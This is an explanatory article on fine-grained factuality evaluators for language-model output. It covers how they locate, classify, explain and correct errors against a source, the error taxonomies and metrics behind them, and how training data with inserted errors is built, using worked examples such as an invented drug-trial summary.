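# Factuality evaluators that locate, explain and correct errors in generated text

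## What a fine-grained factuality evaluator takes in and gives back

A factuality evaluator is a model that checks text from another model, the generator, against a source document. The source may be a report that the generator had to summarise, a page that a search engine retrieved, or a company's own records. The check is needed because large language models (LLMs) write fluent sentences that their sources contradict or do not support. Research papers usually call such content a hallucination, though "factual error" is a plainer name.

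Simple evaluators return a verdict or a score. A fine-grained evaluator marks which words are wrong, names the type of error, explains it using the relevant sentences from the source, and suggests a correction. Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024) set out an early version of this task in *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*. They defined an error as a run of text plus an error type, and trained a model, FAVA, to mark both and suggest an edit. FAVA is now outdated, but later evaluators keep its outline and add to it. For example, the model that Bai, Si and colleagues (2026) trained in *InFi-Check* goes through a text sentence by sentence and also gives evidence and reasons.

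Commercial products use similar formats. Microsoft's *Text Groundedness Detection Operations* shows a response with a yes-or-no flag, a percentage, the unsupported text, its position and length, and a reason. The service can also correct errors. In Microsoft's example, the source refers to version 2.2 of a product, the output refers to version 2.1, and the service changes the output to 2.2.

### A small example with two errors

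Suppose a generator has to summarise this invented notice:

> The trial enrolled 412 patients at nine hospitals. Researchers expect the drug to cut relapses.

It writes:

> The trial enrolled 421 patients at nine hospitals and the drug cut relapses.

The sentence reads well, and nearly all of its words come straight from the source. But two digits have changed places, and an expectation has turned into a result. A full evaluator report would look like this:

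| | Wrong number | Forecast stated as fact |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Not supported | Not supported |
| Location | "421" (starts at character 19, length 3) | "the drug cut relapses" (starts at character 54, length 21) |
| Error type | Circumstance error | Predicate error |
| Evidence sentence | "The trial enrolled 412 patients at nine hospitals." | "Researchers expect the drug to cut relapses." |
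| Explanation | The source gives the enrolment as 412. The output has 421. | The source reports what researchers expect. The output presents it as something that has already happened. |
| Correction | Replace with "412" | Replace with "researchers expect the drug to cut relapses" |

Position numbers start at zero. After both corrections, the output is "The trial enrolled 412 patients at nine hospitals and researchers expect the drug to cut relapses."

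The type names follow Bai and colleagues. In their scheme, circumstance errors involve details such as a changed year or number of victims. Predicate errors concern what the sentence asserts about its subject, and include forecasts rewritten as facts. Other schemes divide errors differently. Mishra and colleagues, for example, would classify a wrong date as an entity error.

The evidence row saves a reviewer from searching a whole forty-page trial protocol to check whether the evaluator is right, though it seems to add little for a two-sentence notice. The evaluator may well be wrong, and it can be wrong in one row but right in another. It could find "421" but propose the wrong correction, "214", or mark the drug claim correctly but give a muddled reason. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, a study of how benchmarks define and measure these errors, therefore warn against giving the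 whole report a single score, which would mix up the abilities to locate, classify and correct an error.

The report has no entry for the nine hospitals, because the source supports them. It would also have no entry if the output had left the hospitals out. An omission may make a summary poor, but the evaluator checks only what the output asserts. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) tested four large models of the GPT-4o generation as evaluators and found that they tended to flag missing details as errors, even when explicitly told to examine only the facts in the output.

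### What a reader cannot do with a single number

The most common alternative is a binary classifier. *MiniCheck* (2024) describes a well-known one. It takes a document and a claim, normally one sentence, and returns 1 (supported) if the model's score is above 0.5 and 0 (unsupported) otherwise. If there are several documents, the claim counts as supported when any one of them supports it.

A perfect classifier of this kind would give the drug-trial sentence a 0. If an editor spots the wrong number, changes it to 412 and runs the check again, the answer is still 0 because the drug claim is still there. The editor can't tell whether the change was right or how many errors remain. Peisakhovsky and colleagues criticize binary labels in general for this reason, since a text with many errors gets the same label as a text with one. A 0 also doesn't distinguish between a claim the source contradicts,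 which the editor should correct by looking up the right value, and a claim the source never mentions, which the editor should probably delete. *MiniCheck* merges the two because contradictions were rare in its benchmark.

Even a continuous score can hide an isolated error if it is averaged over the whole text. Wang, Kulkarni and Qi (2024), in *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*, explain how AlignScore, a model from 2023, computes such a score. AlignScore splits the source into chunks of roughly 350 tokens (word fragments) and the output into sentences. It scores every sentence against every chunk, keeps each sentence's best score, and averages these. If nine sentences score 0.99 and the tenth scores 0.02, the text gets 0.89, which looks fine.

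The score can also change for reasons readers wouldn't expect. Wang and colleagues found that AlignScore gave 0.98 to a correct sentence about mountains with elevations of "2,000 ft", but only 0.02 when they removed the comma. Yet a sentence that misspelt Marie Louise as "Mari Louze" still scored 0.97. A user who saw only the 0.02 would conclude that the sentence about mountains was false, while an explanation would have exposed the problem with the comma.

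FActScore looks at smaller pieces. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, split a text into atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information, and check each one against a chosen knowledge source:

FActScore of a text = supported atomic facts ÷ all atomic facts

A generator's overall score is the average of this fraction over the prompts it answers. The drug-trial output splits naturally into three facts: the trial enrolled 421 patients, it took place at nine hospitals, and the drug cut relapses. Only the second is supported, so the score is 33%. But a different split could add "the trial enrolled patients" as a separate supported fact, which would raise the score for the same output to 50%.

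The measure gives every fact equal weight, so the output "The trial enrolled 412 patients at ninety hospitals and the drug cured everyone" also scores 33%, although a false claim of a cure could do far more harm than a false claim of fewer relapses. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps this assumption, which Min and colleagues state openly. They also point out that a generator can raise its score by writing less. For example, a summary containing only "The trial took place at nine hospitals" would score 100%.

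A single score is still useful for comparing generators. Min and colleagues used an automated version of their score to do this for 6,500 texts from 13 models, which would have cost about $26,000 with human checkers. A binary check that takes little compute suits a filter that has to process millions of sentences. But somebody repairing a text needs to know which words are wrong and what should replace them. The list of failed facts behind the score is a start, but it doesn't provide either.

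### Faithfulness and factuality

A generated text is faithful if it agrees with its source document and factual if it agrees with the facts of the world. As Belikova and Rykov note, a statement can be either one without the other.

Suppose the drug trial ends next year and the drug does cut relapses. The output's claim is then true, but it is still an error against the notice, because nobody could learn it from the notice. Now suppose the notice's figure of 412 patients is a misprint and the trial really enrolled 421. A summary with "412" would be faithful but false. An evaluator that has only the notice cannot catch this, and should not try. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers a handy test: a claim c is faithful if an ordinary reader would agree that "According to the given doc, c is true". The opening words make the document the standard, whether or not the document is correct.

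In practice, even factuality checks compare text with documents. Min and colleagues checked whether Wikipedia supported a fact and did not judge whether it was true in some global sense. FAVA used retrieved documents as a proxy for world knowledge. So a good deal of what papers call factuality is faithfulness to a source retrieved after the text was generated, and a high score means little if the retrieved pages are wrong or irrelevant.

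In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) drew an older distinction between intrinsic errors, which misrepresent material from the source, and extrinsic errors, which add something a reader could not infer from it. Both errors in the drug-trial output are intrinsic because the enrolment figure and the effect on relapses are in the notice, and the output distorts them. If the output had placed the trial at "nine German hospitals", the word "German" would be an extrinsic error, even if the hospitals really were in Germany.

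Whether adding a true detail that is missing from the source should count as an error is disputed. One article in the study by Maynez and colleagues covered a London mayoral race without giving the year of the election. The journalist who wrote the accompanying summary correctly added "2016", and so did one of the models. The researchers thought such additions were acceptable if they were true and made the summary better, and *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) also accepted that they could improve a summary. That is reasonable for a news digest, but much less so for a summary of a contract or a patient's notes, where readers assume every statement comes from the document.

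The same study also gives a reason for caution, since over 90% of the extrinsic errors it found were false as well as unsupported. That figure describes summarisation models from 2020 and is weak evidence of how often current models add something false. More recently, Peisakhovsky and colleagues found that LLMs used as evaluators tended to accept correct information that was missing from the source, because it matched what they had learned in training. If the drug in the notice were a famous one with published results, an LLM might accept "the drug cut relapses" even though the notice didn't support it. The stricter rule, which counts every unsupported statement as an error, at least lets the evaluator judge each statement from the source alone. Users can then use the error type to identify unsupportedsatements and accept the harmless ones.

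### Measuring an evaluator

Four measures come up constantly in tests of evaluators. Precision is the share of flagged errors that are real. Recall is the share of real errors that the evaluator flags. ("Factual precision", the phrase that goes with FActScore, is something else: the share of a generator's facts that the source supports.)

If an evaluator flags only "421" in the drug-trial output, its precision is 100% and its recall is 50%, because it missed the drug claim. If it flags both errors and two correct phrases, its precision is 50% and its recall is 100%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is twice their product divided by their sum, and it stays low if either is low. Both evaluators have an F1 of 0.67, though one misses errors and the other wastes a reviewer's time, so it helps to ask for precision and recall separately. Scores also depend on how closely a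 flagged passage has to match the actual error, and benchmarks differ on that.

Plain accuracy, the share of all judgements that are right, misleads when errors are rare. In *SHAM-Bench*, a benchmark that combines six human-labelled datasets, Huang and Lane (2026) report one group of summaries in which only about 3% of the words were unsupported. An evaluator that never flagged anything would be right about 97% of those words but would find none of the errors, so its recall would be zero. Scores also depend on the size of the unit being judged. In the same paper, GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, reached an F1 of 0.69 at identifying faulty sentences but only 0.50 at identifying the faulty words.

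Balanced accuracy is another way to handle uneven classes. It averages the accuracy for each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Bai and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to name the error type, or the absence of an error, in 519 texts, of which 252 had no error. It got 413 right, or about 80%, but its balanced accuracy was 65%. The score was lower because the model recognised none of the 30 texts with a reversed link between events, such as a swapped order in time, and did poorly on some other types.

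### Three terms from training and testing

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of a particular task. For an evaluator, each example typically pairs a source and a flawed text with the report the model should produce. Bai and colleagues used 15,660 examples.

In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Si and colleagues first fine-tuned their model, then rewarded it for giving a correct verdict and for writing an explanation that led a weaker model to the correct verdict.

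An LLM judge is a language model that grades another model's output. Researchers use one when a correct output, such as an explanation or a correction, could be worded in many ways, so a program cannot simply compare it with an answer key. The judge also makes mistakes, so its grades need checking. Peisakhovsky and colleagues, for instance, compared their judge's decisions with those of people before relying on it.

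## Choosing how to represent and classify an error

Before anyone can train or test an evaluator, they have to choose a form for recording each error, such as a highlighted phrase or a written note, and usually a list of error types. Belikova and Rykov treat these as separate choices, since two benchmarks can evaluate the same unit of text but use quite different error labels. Both are worth settling early because the training examples, answer key and scoring rules depend on them.

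### Five ways to record the same errors

Peisakhovsky and colleagues use a short example to compare five ways of representing an error. In the source, Philips sells more than 250,000 units on Amazon and attracts the authorities' attention. The police investigate for a month and decide that Philips can carry on without restrictions. The summary has three errors: the company under investigation is Amazon instead of Philips, it has just had "a record number of sales" (there is no mention of a record in the source), and the police order it "to cease operations".

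An annotator who may mark only entities, such as the names of people, companies and places, can flag only "Amazon", not the false record or the false order. Marking only entities might be enough for a tool that checks names on invoices, but not for one that checks summaries.

Spans are runs of words of any length, so they can cover all three errors, but it can be unclear where to start and stop. For the false record, an annotator could highlight "record number of sales", "record number" or just "record". If the answer key has "record" and the evaluator marks "record number of sales", the evaluator has found the error, but a score based on matching words gives it a precision of 25%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.40. A span can also mislead. Highlighting "ordered by the police to cease operations" might suggest that somebody else gave the order. Some errors also contain no wrong words. In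 another of the paper's examples, a summary dates the first Moon landing to 16 July 1969. That date is in the source, but it is the date of the launch, four days before the landing.

Atomic facts, the units FActScore uses, are short statements that an annotator marks right or wrong. The annotator would mark "The investigation lasted a month" right and "The police ordered Amazon to cease operations" wrong, but the second mark doesn't show whether the mistake is the company, the police or the order. One mistake can also make several facts wrong, since the wrong company name appears in most of them. Peisakhovsky and colleagues had to add a step that merged duplicate errors when they built a checker of this kind for comparison.

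Question-answer pairs have much the same problem. The question "When was someone investigated?" gets the answer "Following Amazon's record number of sales", which combines a company, a time and a record in one wrong answer. Questions drawn from a faulty summary can also inherit its errors, as in "Why did the police investigate Amazon?", where the question itself contains the error.

Peisakhovsky and colleagues prefer free-text descriptions, which are short notes that each explain one error. For example, a note might explain that the summary names Amazon although the police investigated Philips. Three such notes cover the whole example without disagreement over where each error begins and ends. A note can also explain the misplaced date in the Moon summary.

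Even so, spans are practical because a program can highlight, delete or replace them, and can score them by counting words or characters. It can't do any of this with a description alone. Two people may describe the same error in completely different words, so a person or a model has to decide whether the descriptions match. Peisakhovsky and colleagues used GPT-4o to pair the evaluator's list of errors with the known ones. Compared with human pairings on 140 summaries, its precision was 0.95 and its recall 0.92, which is good, but every score then depends on a second model.

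Good descriptions also take work. The researchers started from notes that other people had written for DeFacto, an earlier dataset of feedback on summaries. Only 25% were usable as they stood. Another 48% needed fairly simple extraction of the separate errors, and 27% needed an expert to split, complete or correct them. A builder who wants descriptions should require each note to cover only one error from the start.

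An evaluator can also give both a span and a description. Bai and colleagues' model quotes the wrong words, explains the problem and writes a corrected sentence. In one example, a text dates a column in Munich to 1714 instead of 1638, and the model quotes "1714" as the location, then explains the error in the year. An editing tool can use the span while a reviewer reads the explanation. Giving both seems best for most builders, as long as the description takes priority when no single run of words is wrong.

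### Four lists of error types

An error type is useful if it helps someone decide what to do next or shows which mistakes a generator keeps making. Researchers made the four lists below for different purposes, so the lists divide errors differently.

*Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) sorts errors by which part of the language is wrong. Within a simple statement, the error can be in the predicate (what happens), the main participants, or circumstances such as time and place. The links between statements can also be wrong, and some statements can't be checked against the source.

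Bai and colleagues reuse this list for InFi-Check but drop grammatical errors, which they regard as a matter of fluency. The FRANK examples in the table come from a source in which the US regulator, the FDA, approves the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, five years after an outbreak. The InFi-Check examples come from several sources.

| Type | FRANK example | InFi-Check example |
|---|---|---|
| Predicate | The FDA rejected the Ebola vaccine | Ticket sales that "should" reach $9 billion have already reached it |
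| Entity | The FDA approved a COVID-19 vaccine | The wrong play as someone's last stage role |
| Circumstance | The approval came in 2014 | 2 students and 10 teachers died, instead of 10 students and 2 teachers |
| Coreference | "They say", with nobody for "they" to refer to | A newspaper, instead of a district attorney, ignores requests for comment |
| Discourse link | Scientists run trials and then sequence the virus, instead of the reverse | Disney announces film delays before a labour dispute ends, instead of after |
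| Extrinsic (FRANK: "out of article") | China has started COVID-19 vaccine trials | A man in the source becomes "a renowned swordsman" |
| Grammatical | "The Ebola vaccine accepted have already started" | Not used |

Only about 1% of the errors in FRANK's 2,250 summaries fell outside its categories, and Bai and colleagues cite this as evidence that the list is nearly complete. But the summaries came from models from 2021 or earlier, and newer models may make other kinds of errors. Bai and colleagues themselves broaden the entity category to include oversimplification, such as reducing "net revenue attributable to the parent company" to "net revenue".

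FAVA's 2024 list of six error types is for answers to open questions, where no document is supplied and the evaluator has to search for evidence. Mishra and colleagues illustrate the types with claims about the footballer Lionel Messi. A wrong birthday is an entity error. A claim that Messi acquired the club PSG, when PSG acquired him, is a relation error. The statement that he was never captain of Argentina is a contradictory sentence, which no small edit can fix. A "famous airplane kick" is invented, "the best soccer player in the world" is subjective, and a claim that he likes singing to his family is unverifiable. An editor can usually fix an entity or relation error by changing a phrase, but should remove the other four kinds.

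Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *HAD*, tried to cover many tasks at once, including summarisation, mathematics, story writing and general questions. They sort errors into 11 types by comparing the output with the instruction, the input, itself and the world.

| What the output conflicts with | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Task type inconsistency | Asked to add up numbers, the model removes duplicates |
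| Instruction | Task requirement inconsistency | Asked for a high-level category, it answers "Market Trends/Stock Market Performance" |
| Input | Contradiction with input content | "Imposter Syndrome" becomes "Imposters Syndrome" |
| Input | Baseless information | Asked to correct a sentence about a barking dog, it adds a squirrel |
| Input | Information omission | In the same task, it leaves out whom the dog was barking at |
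| Itself | Contradiction within output content | A White Grapefruit Mule becomes a Red Grapefruit Mule |
| Itself | Structural incoherence | A recipe lists the milk twice |
| World | Factual recall error | Asked where Messi plays now, it answers "Barcelona" |
| World | Factual inference error | It gives a false reason for pale objects in old cartoons |
| World | Fabricated entity | An underwater "Sapphire Lattice" turns tropical seas turquoise |
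| World | Fictional attribution | Tsar Nicholas II holds secret talks with Britain about a new monarchy in Eastern Europe |

### Supplied documents and open world knowledge

The drug-trial example from the previous section shows how much the choice of list matters. The table applies each list to that example, assuming that FAVA's search finds the notice about the trial.

| Change from the notice | FRANK and InFi-Check | FAVA | HAD |
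|---|---|---|---|
| "421" patients instead of 412 | Circumstance | Entity | Contradiction with input content |
| An expected fall in relapses becomes a fact | Predicate | Relation or contradictory sentence | Contradiction with input content |
| "Nine German hospitals" | Extrinsic | Unverifiable, or no error if another page confirms it | Baseless information |
| No mention of the hospitals | No error | No error | Information omission, if the task required every detail |

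FRANK and InFi-Check suit evaluators that check text against a supplied document, because they define every error type relative to that document. FAVA's types make more sense for evaluators that use a search engine. After a wide search, an evaluator may have grounds to say that something is invented (it doesn't exist) and not just unverifiable (no page supports or contradicts it). With a single document, the evaluator can't tell the two apart, since a two-sentence notice can't prove that a hospital doesn't exist.

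HAD's list works in both settings, but the evaluator must be told the task. Baseless information is an error in a summary, which should stick to its source, but not in an answer to a request for new information. The list is unbalanced for document checking alone, because eight of its types concern something other than the supplied document (two for instructions, two for internal consistency and four for world facts), while almost every distortion of the document falls into one category.

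The open-world types also depend on the information available to the evaluator. When Xu and colleagues gave their 14-billion-parameter model a relevant Wikipedia passage, its F1 for factual inference errors rose from 27% to 52%. Their main definition of fictional attribution covers claims that reliable sources can neither directly confirm nor disprove, but their annotation rules require that careful reasoning can refute the claim, so anyone who adopts the list should choose one of the two definitions.

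Omissions are hard to mark as spans because the missing words aren't in the output. HAD quotes them from the input instead. In one example, the output leaves out that Sophie was tired "after a long day at school", and HAD returns those words as the span. An interface would need to show them as an insertion. Lists of error types that don't include omissions still need a rule for omissions that change the meaning. In InFi-Check, shortening "In France and Italy, he wrote his last work" to "In France" counts as an entity error.

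Longer lists of error types are possible, but narrow types are often too rare to score reliably. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a corpus for checking Arabic answers, has 22 narrow types within five broad ones. Even two of the broad types make up only 1.5% and 1.1% of its errors. A tester would need about 9,000 errors to collect 100 examples of the rarer one.

To combine datasets, builders can merge error types into broader ones, but they have to check which examples then count as error-free. To test for contradictions, *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) merges the entity, relation and contradictory types of FAVABench, the benchmark that accompanies FAVA. It leaves out responses whose only errors are fabrications, such as an invented quotation, because they could otherwise be counted as error-free.

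### How far people agree on types

For FAVABench, Mishra and colleagues asked 20 students to annotate answers from three 2023 models, with two students per answer. Agreement was 75.1% on whether a sentence contained an error and 60.3% on the exact type. The paper mentions Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for chance agreement, but reports percentages, so it is unclear whether these figures are corrected for chance.

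Pagnoni and colleagues found a similar drop in agreement with a different list of error types. On a related kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement among their three annotators was 0.58 on whether a sentence was factual and 0.39 on the error category for sentences that all three considered wrong. *HIVE* (2026) also found less agreement about types than about correctness, and therefore reports type accuracy only as a secondary diagnostic.

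If two trained people choose different error types this often, an evaluator's answer may be reasonable even when it differs from the answer key. Testers should therefore score classification separately from detection, and accept more than one type where annotators differed. Mishra and colleagues avoided another source of disagreement by asking only whether a sentence contained a given type of error, without requiring the exact span.

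Very high scores for classifying error types also need scrutiny. The Qwen version of Bai and colleagues' model reached a balanced accuracy of 92.3% on InFi-Check-FG, where the researchers knew each error's type because they had chosen which error to insert. On FRANK, where people labelled real model errors, it reached 38.7%, compared with 31.8% for GPT-4o. Summaries with several errors account for some of the gap between datasets, but the gap still suggests that a model can learn one dataset's labelling conventions without learning to apply the types elsewhere.

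Merging error types shows how much of a model's difficulty comes from confusing one label with another. With one worked example in its prompt, GPT-4o scored 64.7% on InFi-Check-FG with all seven labels, including "no error". It scored 81.8% when Bai and colleagues merged the labels into four, and 90.0% with two. DeepSeek-V3.2, a model from 2025, called 38 of 64 coreference errors entity errors. A reader could defend either label in the case of the newspaper that ignored requests for comment. Overlapping labels don't explain every mistake, however, as GPT-4o correctly classified only 51% of the coreference and discourse-link errors even with four labels.

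### Do types help an evaluator find errors?

Training a model to name the type of each error might help it detect errors, or might only add another way for it to make mistakes. Two papers that tested this report conflicting results. Each trained one model with error types and another with only two labels, for text with and without errors.

| Model and test | Measure | With types | Two labels |
|---|---|---|---|
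| InFi-Check: InFi-Check-FG | Balanced accuracy | 92.3 | 82.7 |
| InFi-Check: FRANK | Balanced accuracy | 80.8 | 72.0 |
| InFi-Check: six other benchmarks | Average macro-F1 | 83.7 | 69.9 |
| HAD: HADTest | Accuracy | 89.1 | 87.8 |
| HAD: HaluEval, dialogue | Accuracy | 82.3 | 82.2 |
| HAD: HaluEval, general | Accuracy | 79.9 | 76.6 |
| HAD: HaluEval, question answering | Accuracy | 86.7 | 92.4 |
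| HAD: HaluEval, summarisation | Accuracy | 81.4 | 84.6 |
| HAD: FactCHD | Micro-F1 | 66.8 | 60.2 |
| HAD: FaithBench | Balanced accuracy | 51.9 | 57.7 |

Macro-F1 averages the F1 of each class, while micro-F1 pools the individual decisions and computes a single F1 from them. All the figures are percentages. The 92.3 in the first row matches the InFi-Check model's score for naming exact types. Elsewhere, Bai and colleagues report 93.45 for the two-way task, which would make the gap slightly wider.

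The typed InFi-Check model scored higher than the two-label version on every benchmark, by between 5.5 and 18.7 points on the six in the third row. On those six, the two-label version scored below the same Qwen3-8B model without any training, which averaged 73.6. For HAD, using types improved results on FactCHD, which tests factual knowledge, but worsened them on both summarisation tests. The two-label version of HAD was also better at locating errors on HADTest (an F1 of 78.7% against 76.0%) and at correcting them (81.9% against 78.0%).

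HAD's comparison better isolates the effect of type labels, which were the main difference between its two versions. Both had the same mix of training data and still produced a span and a correction. Bai and colleagues don't make clear whether their two-label model still wrote evidence, explanations and corrections. If it didn't, the gap may have little to do with types. In a separate test on their Llama version, removing explanations and corrections while keeping the types lowered balanced accuracy from 90.9% to 75.0%.

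The balance of the training data may also have contributed. Faulty texts outnumber correct ones by about 3.5 to 1 in InFi-Check's training set, against 2 to 1 in HAD's. "No error" is the largest single class in the InFi-Check set when there are seven labels but a small minority when there are two, which could bias a model towards flagging everything.

The order of the output could matter too. HAD has to name one of its error types before it locates the error, and because a language model writes from left to right, a wrong type can cause mistakes in the rest of the answer. InFi-Check names the type last, after the evidence and the explanation. Neither paper tests these possibilities, and each compares only one pair of trained models.

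Some of the benefit may come from asking for specific errors, whether or not they have types. Peisakhovsky and colleagues prompted four large models from 2024 to list every error in a summary, and counted the summary as faulty if the list wasn't empty. The lists described the errors but didn't assign types. This method gave a higher F1 than asking the same models for a yes or no. The yes-or-no question made the models more cautious, so they missed more errors.

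The case for using error types to aid detection is weak, at least for checking summaries against a document. Types are still worth including if reviewers will use them to sort errors or developers will use them to study a generator. *Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators* (Alfano, Al Marjani and colleagues, 2025) included FRANK's categories in its prompt even though it scored only whether each sentence was faithful. A builder can test whether types help by training two versions of an evaluator, one with type labels and one without, and keeping the explanations, corrections and balance of examples the same.

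### Texts with more than one error

Xu and colleagues trained HAD on texts with a single altered span, and it can report only one. Given the drug-trial sentence, it would miss either the wrong number or the false claim about relapses. Xu and colleagues suggest splitting a text into smaller units first. That would separate the two drug-trial errors, but it wouldn't help with "The police ordered Amazon to cease operations", where the wrong company and the wrong decision are in the same short statement.

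InFi-Check gives each sentence a separate entry, but each entry has only one error type. For a sentence with several errors, Bai and colleagues propose fixing the most obvious one and running the model again, arguing that one error usually dominates. This is open to doubt because the faulty summaries in Peisakhovsky and colleagues' data contained nearly two errors each on average, and the examples they print are single sentences. Repeated passes also take time, at roughly 34 to 38 seconds per text on InFi-Check-FG, and a bad first correction could cause further errors in the second pass.

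An evaluator can mark several errors in the same passage. FAVA places a separate tag around each error, and in a human evaluation of 50 outputs it marked an average of 2.4 errors per passage. *HalluTruthQA-4K* likewise assigns types to spans instead of whole responses, because one answer may combine a wrong name with a fabricated source. When errors overlap, a list works better than tags inside the text, because each item can have its own span, type and description even if two spans share some words.

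The scoring rule must also allow for several errors. If a tester accepts any error type in the answer key, an evaluator that finds one of three errors gets full marks. If the tester checks each type separately, as Bai and colleagues did for the 38.7% result on FRANK, an evaluator that can give only one answer loses marks even when that answer is right.

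## Making training data with known errors

To learn to mark, classify and correct errors, an evaluator needs thousands of examples where this has already been done. Paying people to write them is slow. When Mishra and colleagues built their test set, FAVABench, each response took an annotator about ten minutes and cost $3.50. At that rate, the 35,074 examples they used to train FAVA would have required about 5,800 hours and $123,000, not including any checks of the annotators' work.

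Most builders of this training data take a correct text, have a language model put an error into it, and record the change.

### How one change produces three labels

Suppose the drug-trial notice from before now has a correct summary: "The trial enrolled 412 patients at nine hospitals and researchers expect the drug to cut relapses." The builder asks a model to insert a circumstance error, and it changes "412" to "421". The builder then asks for a predicate error, and the model changes "researchers expect the drug to cut relapses" to "the drug cut relapses". The result is the same faulty sentence as before, but now the builder knows exactly what is wrong with it.

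| Label | Wrong number | Forecast stated as fact | Where the label comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | "421" | "the drug cut relapses" | Comparing the two versions |
| Error type | Circumstance | Predicate | The request to the inserting model |
| Correction | "412" | "researchers expect the drug to cut relapses" | The original wording |

Explanations and evidence take a little more work. The builder can ask the model that inserts the errors to explain each change when making it, and can find the evidence sentences before changing anything. The original summary can also serve as an example with no errors.

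The labels can still be wrong. If the "correct" summary already said "ten hospitals", the record would leave that error out and the evaluator would learn to ignore it. If the inserting model changed "412 patients" to "more than 400 patients", the summary would still be true but the record would list the change as an error. The model might also reword a second phrase without recording the change. Much of the work in the pipelines below goes into preventing or catching such mistakes.

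### FAVA: several errors in one passage

Mishra and colleagues started with about 30,000 Wikipedia passages and 5,000 question-answer pairs. ChatGPT rewrote each Wikipedia passage in a randomly chosen genre, such as a blog article or a tweet, so that FAVA wouldn't be trained only on encyclopaedic prose. The rewriting could introduce errors that nobody recorded.

ChatGPT or GPT-4 then inserted errors one type at a time, guided by an instruction and a few examples of each type. Each new pass had to keep the earlier errors. The model marked deleted words with one kind of tag and inserted words with another. For the drug trial, it would tag "412" for deletion and "421" for insertion, then do the same for the claim about relapses.

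The researchers then turned this into a training example. They removed the tags and the original words to get the faulty text that FAVA would receive as input. They swapped the tags to get the output that FAVA had to produce, with "421" marked for deletion and "412" for insertion. They discarded examples in which the model had inserted an error without tagging it. They also added four other Wikipedia paragraphs to each example and shuffled the order, so FAVA had to identify the relevant paragraph.

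The Wikipedia examples contain 3.1 errors on average and the question-answer examples 1.4, so FAVA was trained on texts with several errors. Each of the six error types makes up roughly 15% of the total. Annotators for FAVABench found a very different mix in real model outputs, where 48% of the errors were entity errors. An even mix gives the evaluator enough examples of rare types, but it could also make it report them too often.

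### HAD: five attempts and a written checklist

Xu and colleagues collected correct outputs from existing datasets for each kind of task HAD covers. They decided by hand which of their 11 error types could occur in each dataset. For instance, an invented person is an error in an answer about history but not in a short story.

They then drew 10,000 items for each error type. For each item, GPT-4o received the definition of the error type, three examples and the correct output, and had to change only one span. It made five attempts per item, with settings that encouraged variety.

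GPT-4o also checked the results against a written list of criteria. For every error type, the marked span had to contain an error and the rest of the output had to be free of errors. Some criteria applied only to particular types. For baseless information, the change had to add something that wasn't in the input without contradicting it. If the original were the drug-trial summary, "nine German hospitals" would pass, but "ten hospitals" would fail because it contradicts the notice and so belongs to another type.

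The pass rate was 82.3%, which left 90,088 faulty examples. That is close to 82.3% of 110,000, so the researchers seem to have kept about one example per item despite the five attempts. The final training set had 90,172 examples, including correct ones.

Human checkers were stricter. To build their test set, HADTest, Xu and colleagues drew 1,240 faulty items from the data they had constructed, and two of the researchers independently checked each one against the same criteria. Only 66.37% passed. The team repaired many of the others by hand but did not do this for the training data, so perhaps a third of its faulty examples fail at least one criterion. The share could differ because the test items, unlike the training items, were spread evenly over tasks and error types. An example with the wrong error type or a badly placed span may still be good enough to train a yes-or-no detector, but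 it does more harm to an evaluator that has to classify and locate errors.

The automatic check seems to have made little difference. A model trained on unfiltered examples scored a macro-F1 of 75.65% on HADTest's error types, compared with 76.29% for the model trained on filtered ones. One possible reason is that GPT-4o, when checking examples, misses the same kinds of mistakes it makes when writing them.

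### InFi-Check: evidence first, then nine kinds of change

The pipeline that Bai and colleagues built puts more effort into making sure the starting text is correct. It has five stages:

1. A model writes a summary of a news or encyclopaedia article of 300 to 1,000 words.
2. Another model finds the evidence sentences for each sentence of the summary. Three models vote on whether the evidence is sufficient. If it isn't, a model rewrites the sentence and the vote is repeated.
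3. A model receives the summary, its evidence and a target error type. It analyses the original content, plans a change and writes a justification for it.
4. The model writes the faulty sentence.
5. The pipeline assembles the full record, sentence by sentence, with the evidence, error type, explanation and correction.

The researchers ran these stages with two sets of models so that the evaluator's training data wouldn't all be in the style of one set. One used GPT-4o to insert the errors, and the other used Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

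Stage 3 uses nine strategies. To illustrate them, suppose the notice about the drug trial is longer and a correct summary reads: "The trial enrolled 412 patients at nine hospitals. Dr Silva, who runs it, expects the drug to cut severe relapses. The regulator asked for more data, so the maker paid for a second trial."

| Strategy | Error type | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Swap a relation | Predicate | The trial rejected 412 patients |
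| Turn a forecast into a fact | Predicate | The drug cut severe relapses |
| Swap entities | Entity | The regulator paid for a second trial |
| Compress a phrase | Entity | Dr Silva expects the drug to cut relapses |
| Swap circumstances | Circumstance | The trial enrolled nine patients at 412 hospitals |
| Swap pronouns | Coreference | They expect the drug to cut severe relapses (as if the patients expected it) |
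| Merge sentences | Coreference | The regulator asked for more data and paid for a second trial |
| Reverse a logical link | Discourse link | The maker paid for a second trial, so the regulator asked for more data |
| Add outside information | Extrinsic | The trial enrolled 412 patients at nine German hospitals |

Several of these errors use only words from the source, so an evaluator can't find them by looking for unfamiliar names or numbers. Compression errors are the hardest to create correctly, because a shorter phrase is often an accurate paraphrase. Bai and colleagues added a two-step check to confirm that the shortening changed the meaning.

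Each summary gives up to ten examples, one for each strategy plus the original. Annotators with a master's degree or doctorate checked 100 examples from the training set and found no problem in 78. In 11, the summary contained an error that was labeled as correct, and in 6 the evidence was incomplete or otherwise faulty. The other 5 had a problem with the inserted error: 3 weren't errors, 1 had the wrong type and 1 had a bad justification. Even after the voting and rewriting, errors in the supposedly correct text caused more bad labels than the inserted errors did.

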